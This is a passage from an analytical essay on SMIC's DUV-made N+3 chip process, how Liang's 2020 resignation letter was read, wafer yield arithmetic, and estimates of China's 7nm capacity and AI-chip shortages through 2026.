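The lowest wiring layer has a pitch of 32.5nm, which is too fine for double patterning, and its structure is consistent with quadruple patterning. The wires alternate between about 21.5nm and 24nm in width, with gaps of only about 10nm between them. A teardown can't identify the machines used, so the evidence that SMIC made N+3 without EUV is that it had no EUV machine and used patterning it is very unlikely to have chosen if it had one.

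SMIC also made its standard cells smaller without finer printing by changing their layout. Each transistor in the Kirin 9030's standard cells has only two fins, while early FinFET processes used three or four. SMIC also placed the gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of to one side, a change TSMC did not make in N6. With fewer fins, however, each transistor carries less current.

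N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for N6. This estimate is based on the sizes of two common logic circuits, so it describes the process rather than the average density of a whole phone chip.

The lowest wiring layer is also finer than the 36nm wiring in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on the much newer 18A process. But this layer only connects transistors within a cell. Intel can use looser wiring there because 18A delivers power from the back of the chip, leaving the front free for signals. Overall, N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A.

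### Is it 7nm or 5nm?

N+3 is a 7nm-class process by density. STEEL Team and colleagues put TSMC's N5 and Samsung's SF4 at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which places N+3 only about a fifth of the way from N6 to N5. TechInsights likewise called it a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology and found it significantly less scaled than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

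The case for "near 5nm" is based mostly on performance. A week after that finding, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching 5nm-class technology. Xie also said China's logic chips were performing at the level of 7nm and 5nm.

But a phone's speed is a poor guide to its process, because it also depends on the design. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its graphics processor slightly beats that of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 in two tests. Its main processor core does worse. Apple's M1, which TSMC made on 5nm in 2020, is 57% faster on integer calculations when both use about 4.5 watts.

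Part of that gap comes from Huawei's design. The M1's core does 35% more work per clock cycle, and its higher clock speed accounts for the other 16% or so. The process probably explains much of the difference in clock speed. The process also limits the design, since a denser one leaves room for larger cores. The gap is wider against newer chips, and one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using less than a quarter of the power.

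"Late 7nm-class" seems the fairest label. It is also roughly where TSMC puts N6, despite the 6 in the name.

The measurements don't show how many N+3 chips work. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested, expected significant yield problems because SMIC had shrunk the wiring so far using DUV. That is a reasonable inference from the structure, but he was not reporting a measured yield.

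### The position in late 2026

Huawei was still launching phones with N+3 chips in October 2026. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) lists the Kirin 9030 as the processor of the basic Mate 90. The top model has the newer Kirin 9050 Pro, which uses what Huawei calls logic folding, splitting a circuit between stacked pieces of silicon. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) reports a teardown that confirmed the stacking but did not establish which SMIC process the chip uses. Stacking fits more transistors into the same package area even if the process stays the same, so it isn't evidence of a 5nm node. Stacking is closer to the kind of work that attracted Chiang to SMIC in 2020.

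No teardown has yet found an SMIC chip as dense as TSMC's 5nm chips. McGuire told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), shortly before TechInsights identified N+3, that China still could not make 5nm chips without EUV. The density measurements of N+3 support his claim.

STEEL Team and colleagues also suggest that DUV could still produce denser chips. They described a hypothetical N+4 that would match N5's density by using fewer wires in each cell and placing the gates closer together. At least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning. They thought each change was plausible, but expected the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error.

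There is only laboratory work for 3nm. *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers made working transistors with gates that surround stacked sheets of silicon, the type foundries use at about that node. Shilov judged a complete 3nm process to be years away.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip, largely because the team struggled to get optics as precise as those ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

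In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source of just over 15 watts, which it hoped to commercialise in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* pointed out that a lithography machine needs more than a light source. Experts cited in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade.

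ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. China may well be quicker because it can copy a machine that already exists, but if it produced a working chip in 2030, it would still need more time to fill a factory with reliable machines.

Liang's condition has therefore held in the narrow sense that the EUV machines did not arrive and SMIC has not shown a 5nm-class process. But SMIC has still moved beyond 7nm without them. N+3 is clearly denser than N+2, and Huawei sells phones that use it. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the eight technologies went into N+3.

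## How much the letter revealed about China's chipmaking capacity

### How people read it

In December 2020 most people read Liang's letter as news about SMIC's management. Bernstein's analysts expected his departure to set the company back, and the South China Morning Post quoted Stewart Randall, a Shanghai consultant, as saying SMIC "needs stable management right now". Zafar's article was unusual in treating the letter as a source on SMIC's production plans, but its headline predicted that Liang's exit would gut them.

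Industry analysts told Caixin that SMIC was almost certain to fall back on older technology. A person at one of SMIC's joint ventures pointed to the 55nm process, which relied relatively little on American technology. SMIC's management did say in early 2021 that it would focus on expanding capacity for processes older than 14nm, according to DIGITIMES, but the company also carried on with 7nm.

The technical claims attracted more interest in July 2022, after TechInsights found SMIC's 7nm-class technology in the MinerVa bitcoin miner. Tech Wire Asia's *While the US gathers allies, China silently achieved semiconductor breakthrough* cited the letter to support the view that SMIC could make 7nm chips with DUV machines. Zafar, in *China's Largest Chipmaker Copied TSMC's Chip Designs Say Reports*, wrote that details of SMIC's 7nm process first appeared in the letter. He also wrote that Liang had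 promised both risk and mass production for April 2021, but Liang had promised only risk production. Both articles connected the letter with the miner's chip, but SMIC made that chip on N+1, and Liang's "7nm" was probably N+2.

SMIC's plans had been public for most of a year before the letter. Hutcheson, in *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*, a newsletter for TechInsights, recalled that SMIC was working on 7nm in 2018 and 2019 and had announced in early 2020 that risk production would start in the fourth quarter. Those dates match what Liang told analysts about N+1. Hutcheson admitted that many people who knew of the plans, himself included, had not believed the process was commercially feasible.

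Governments and think tanks seem to have hardly used the letter. CSIS, writing about Huawei's phone in 2023, took SMIC's planned 7nm capacity from a June 2020 report by a Chinese broker, Guolian Securities, and the 7nm yield from industry sources. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) relied on sources such as SemiAnalysis, the Congressional Research Service and the press.

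CSIS was struck by how many American leaders Huawei's phone had surprised. They could have learned from the letter that, three days before the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, the executive in charge of the company's research considered 7nm finished, though not that Huawei was about to return to 5G phones. Even if he exaggerated somewhat, his claim suggested that new export rules would come too late to stop SMIC from developing 7nm and could mainly affect how many 7nm chips it made.

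### From a finished process to large output

A reader could conclude from the letter that China would soon make advanced chips in large numbers only by accepting that the letter was genuine, that Liang was in a position to know, that he had reason to be accurate, that a finished process would lead to products, and that products would lead to large output.

Nobody authenticated the letter in full, but SMIC's reference to a "conditional" resignation makes a forgery unlikely. The letter's main technical claim turned out to be right, but this is weak evidence of authenticity, since a forger could have assembled most of the paragraph on 7nm from Liang's public remarks to analysts.

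Liang certainly knew whether his engineers had finished a process. He probably also knew the yield and capacity figures and left them out of the letter. A head of research might not know how well a factory was making customers' chips, which is a separate job, but Liang was also co-chief executive and had answered analysts' questions about N+1 production a month before the letter.

Liang's incentives to be accurate were more mixed. The directors could have checked his claims with SMIC's engineers, and Chiang, who was about to join the board, had run research at TSMC and was well qualified to judge a 7nm process. But Liang was also asking the company to evaluate his three years of work, which gave him a reason to overstate his progress. EqualOcean, a Chinese business news site, reported that SMIC's operating income under Liang had disappointed the chairman, so technical progress was the best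 thing he had to show.

Liang overstated how far SMIC's N+1 process had come, but he seems to have slightly exaggerated real progress rather than made it up. A careful reader in 2020 could have accepted that SMIC had some sort of working 7nm process while doubting that it was quite as ready as he claimed.

There was also a real chance that the process would never lead to products. The Taipei Times gave the example of Intel, which once led the industry but spent five years stuck on one generation because it could not make enough working chips for production to be profitable. SMIC had also just lost Huawei as a customer.

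Hutcheson doubted that 7nm was commercially feasible, but SMIC did not necessarily have to make a profit on it. The Taipei Times noted that Beijing might cover the losses to secure a domestic supply. CSIS later estimated that the government could buy 35,000 wafers a month for $4.2 billion a year, at $10,000 a wafer, roughly what Apple had paid TSMC for 7nm. By comparison, China was then reportedly preparing a new $40 billion chip fund. SMIC's 7nm chips did reach the market, first in the miner and then in Huawei's phone.

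The argument fails when it infers large output from the existence of products. A factory's monthly output of working chips is the number of wafers it processes multiplied by the number of chips per wafer and by the yield. Liang didn't give the number of wafers or the yield, and he didn't name a product from which a reader could work out the size of the chips. He didn't mention cost either.

According to the Guolian report, SMIC intended to reach 35,000 wafers a month of 7nm at its newest Shanghai factory, SN2, but gave no date. The report was more informative about capacity than Liang's letter, though the plan was a poor guide to what followed. In 2023 an industry source told CSIS that SMIC's two FinFET factories had a combined capacity of 35,000 wafers a month and used about a third of it, or roughly 12,000 wafers, for 7nm. This was almost three years after Liang said development was complete.

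Even a product on sale is little evidence of how many chips SMIC can make. After TechInsights took apart Huawei's phone, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, still listed the yield and SMIC's ability to make 7nm chips at scale as open questions. Counting Huawei's AI chips can also overstate SMIC's output, because SMIC did not make all of them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of silicon for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, in violation of export controls.

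### How many chips come from one wafer

The same process can look productive or almost useless depending on the size of the chip. A standard wafer is a disc 300mm across, with an area of about 70,700 mm². The number of whole chips that fit on it is roughly:

chips = (wafer area ÷ chip area) − (π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × chip area))

MinerVa's miner chip measures 4.6 × 4.2 mm, or 19.3 mm². Dividing the wafer's area by the chip's gives about 3,660 chips, and subtracting about 150 incomplete ones around the edge leaves about 3,500. The same wafer would hold only about 80 AI chips of 660 mm².

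In a simple model where defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a chip, the share of working chips is:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit area)

The table uses two assumed defect rates. The first, 0.5 defects per square centimetre, is illustrative. The second, about 0.26, is implied by a case that Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, worked through, in which 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work.

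| Chip | Area | Chips on a wafer | Working chips at 0.5 defects per cm² | Working chips at 0.26 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa's miner chip | 19.3 mm² | 3,500 | 3,180 (91%) | 3,340 (95%) |
| Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor | 107 mm² | 600 | 350 (59%) | 450 (76%) |
| Medium AI chip | 400 mm² | 143 | 19 (14%) | 51 (35%) |
| Large AI chip | 660 mm² | 81 | 3 (4%) | 15 (18%) |

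At the higher defect rate, one wafer yields about a thousand times as many working miner chips as large AI chips, although the AI chip is only 34 times the size. If the wafer costs $10,000, each working miner chip costs about $3 and each working AI chip more than $3,300. Roughly halving the defect rate yields only 5% more working miner chips but nearly five times as many large AI chips.

The real numbers would differ somewhat because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the model predicts. Designers also often build spare circuits into large chips so that the company can sell some of the imperfect ones.

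Huawei's chip designs fit this arithmetic. Its Ascend 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve the yield, because it expected to depend more on SMIC for the 950. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would supply enough working pieces for one or two 910Cs but nearly ten 950s.

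The MinerVa chip was therefore about the easiest product SMIC could have chosen. Anyone who took it in 2022 as proof of Liang's claim, and then as a sign that China could make its own AI chips in quantity, would have overlooked most of the difficulty of making them.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

SMIC still does not say how many 7nm wafers it can make. McGuire told Congress that SMIC South, an SMIC subsidiary, had China's largest 7nm production line, but did not give the line's capacity. Most published estimates come from SemiAnalysis or unnamed industry sources. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes a later CSIS report on SMIC's target for the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises a report on China as a whole by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

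| Source | Date | What the figure covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2023 | SMIC's 7nm production | About 12,000 |
| CSIS, quoted by Wccftech | 2025 | SMIC's 7nm target for the end of 2025 | 50,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 | Nearly 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below | 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
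| Nikkei, summarised by TrendForce | February 2026 | China's output at 7nm and possibly 5nm performance levels | Fewer than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |

TrendForce doesn't give the period for Nikkei's figures, but they are presumably monthly. If so, the estimates for the end of 2025 and early 2026 differ by more than a factor of two, even though Nikkei's includes other Chinese companies as well as SMIC. This may be partly because SemiAnalysis was estimating capacity while Nikkei's sources were describing output, and new equipment takes time to reach full use. But it would be strange for more than half of SMIC's 7nm capacity to be idle when customers wanted more.

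By any of these figures, 7nm is a small part of SMIC's capacity. TrendForce reported that the company's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.059 million wafers a month, measured in 8-inch wafers. A 300mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so 45,000 of them a month would be about 10% of the total and 20,000 about 4%.

The yield estimates are even rougher. Industry sources told CSIS in 2023 that SMIC's 7nm yield was about 50%, compared with the 76% TSMC had reached early in its own 7nm production. The later CSIS report put it at 20% for fully working AI chips. The two SMIC figures aren't directly comparable because the chips are different sizes. In the simple model above, a 50% yield on Huawei's phone processor implies about 0.65 defects per square centimetre, while 20% on a chip of 665 mm² implies about 0.24. If both estimates are right, SMIC's process had improved a lot. Patel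 and colleagues still called its yields poor in September 2025, and said SMIC gave relatively little of its capacity to Ascend chips because smaller phone processors made better business sense.

### The shortage of chips for AI

By mid-2026 Chinese designers wanted more 7nm-class wafers than they could get. Amanda Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, considered this shortage a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia, the leading American AI-chip company, than any lack of design skill. The designer Cambricon was aiming for half a million AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that SMIC could give it more wafers only by adjusting its commitments to other important customers, including Huawei.

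SMIC benefited from the demand. In the second quarter of 2026, it used 93.7% of its capacity, earned more than $3 billion in quarterly revenue for the first time and told customers to expect higher prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). These figures cover all its processes, so they don't show how full the 7nm lines were.

Memory may limit Huawei more than SMIC does. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that Chinese HBM would be enough for only about 240,000 of them. The rest would use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or slower memory. Patel and colleagues also thought that HBM had replaced SMIC as the constraint on Huawei.

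A rough calculation suggests how the two shortages are compatible. About 1.07 million of Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950s, and making them would take between 3,500 and 9,200 wafers a month at the two defect rates in the table. Huawei's phones could need more. Analysts reported in 2023 that Huawei hoped to sell 60 million phones the following year, which would take 11,000 to 14,000 wafers a month if all of them had a processor the size of the Kirin 9000S. The total is about 15,000 to 23,000 wafers a month. If Nikkei's figure is right, Huawei alone could use nearly everything China makes, which would explain why other designers are short of chips. If SMIC has 60,000 wafers a month, there should be plenty left for them. The reports of a shortage therefore fit Nikkei's lower figure better, although Huawei's current phone sales and SMIC's actual defect rate could change the result.

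Other factories are starting to add capacity. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong, SMIC's main domestic rival, should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories. But *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that Zhao, SMIC's other co-chief executive, said in November 2026 that the industry expected a severe capacity crunch in 2027 that would last until at least the middle of 2028, and that computing chips might stay scarce after that.
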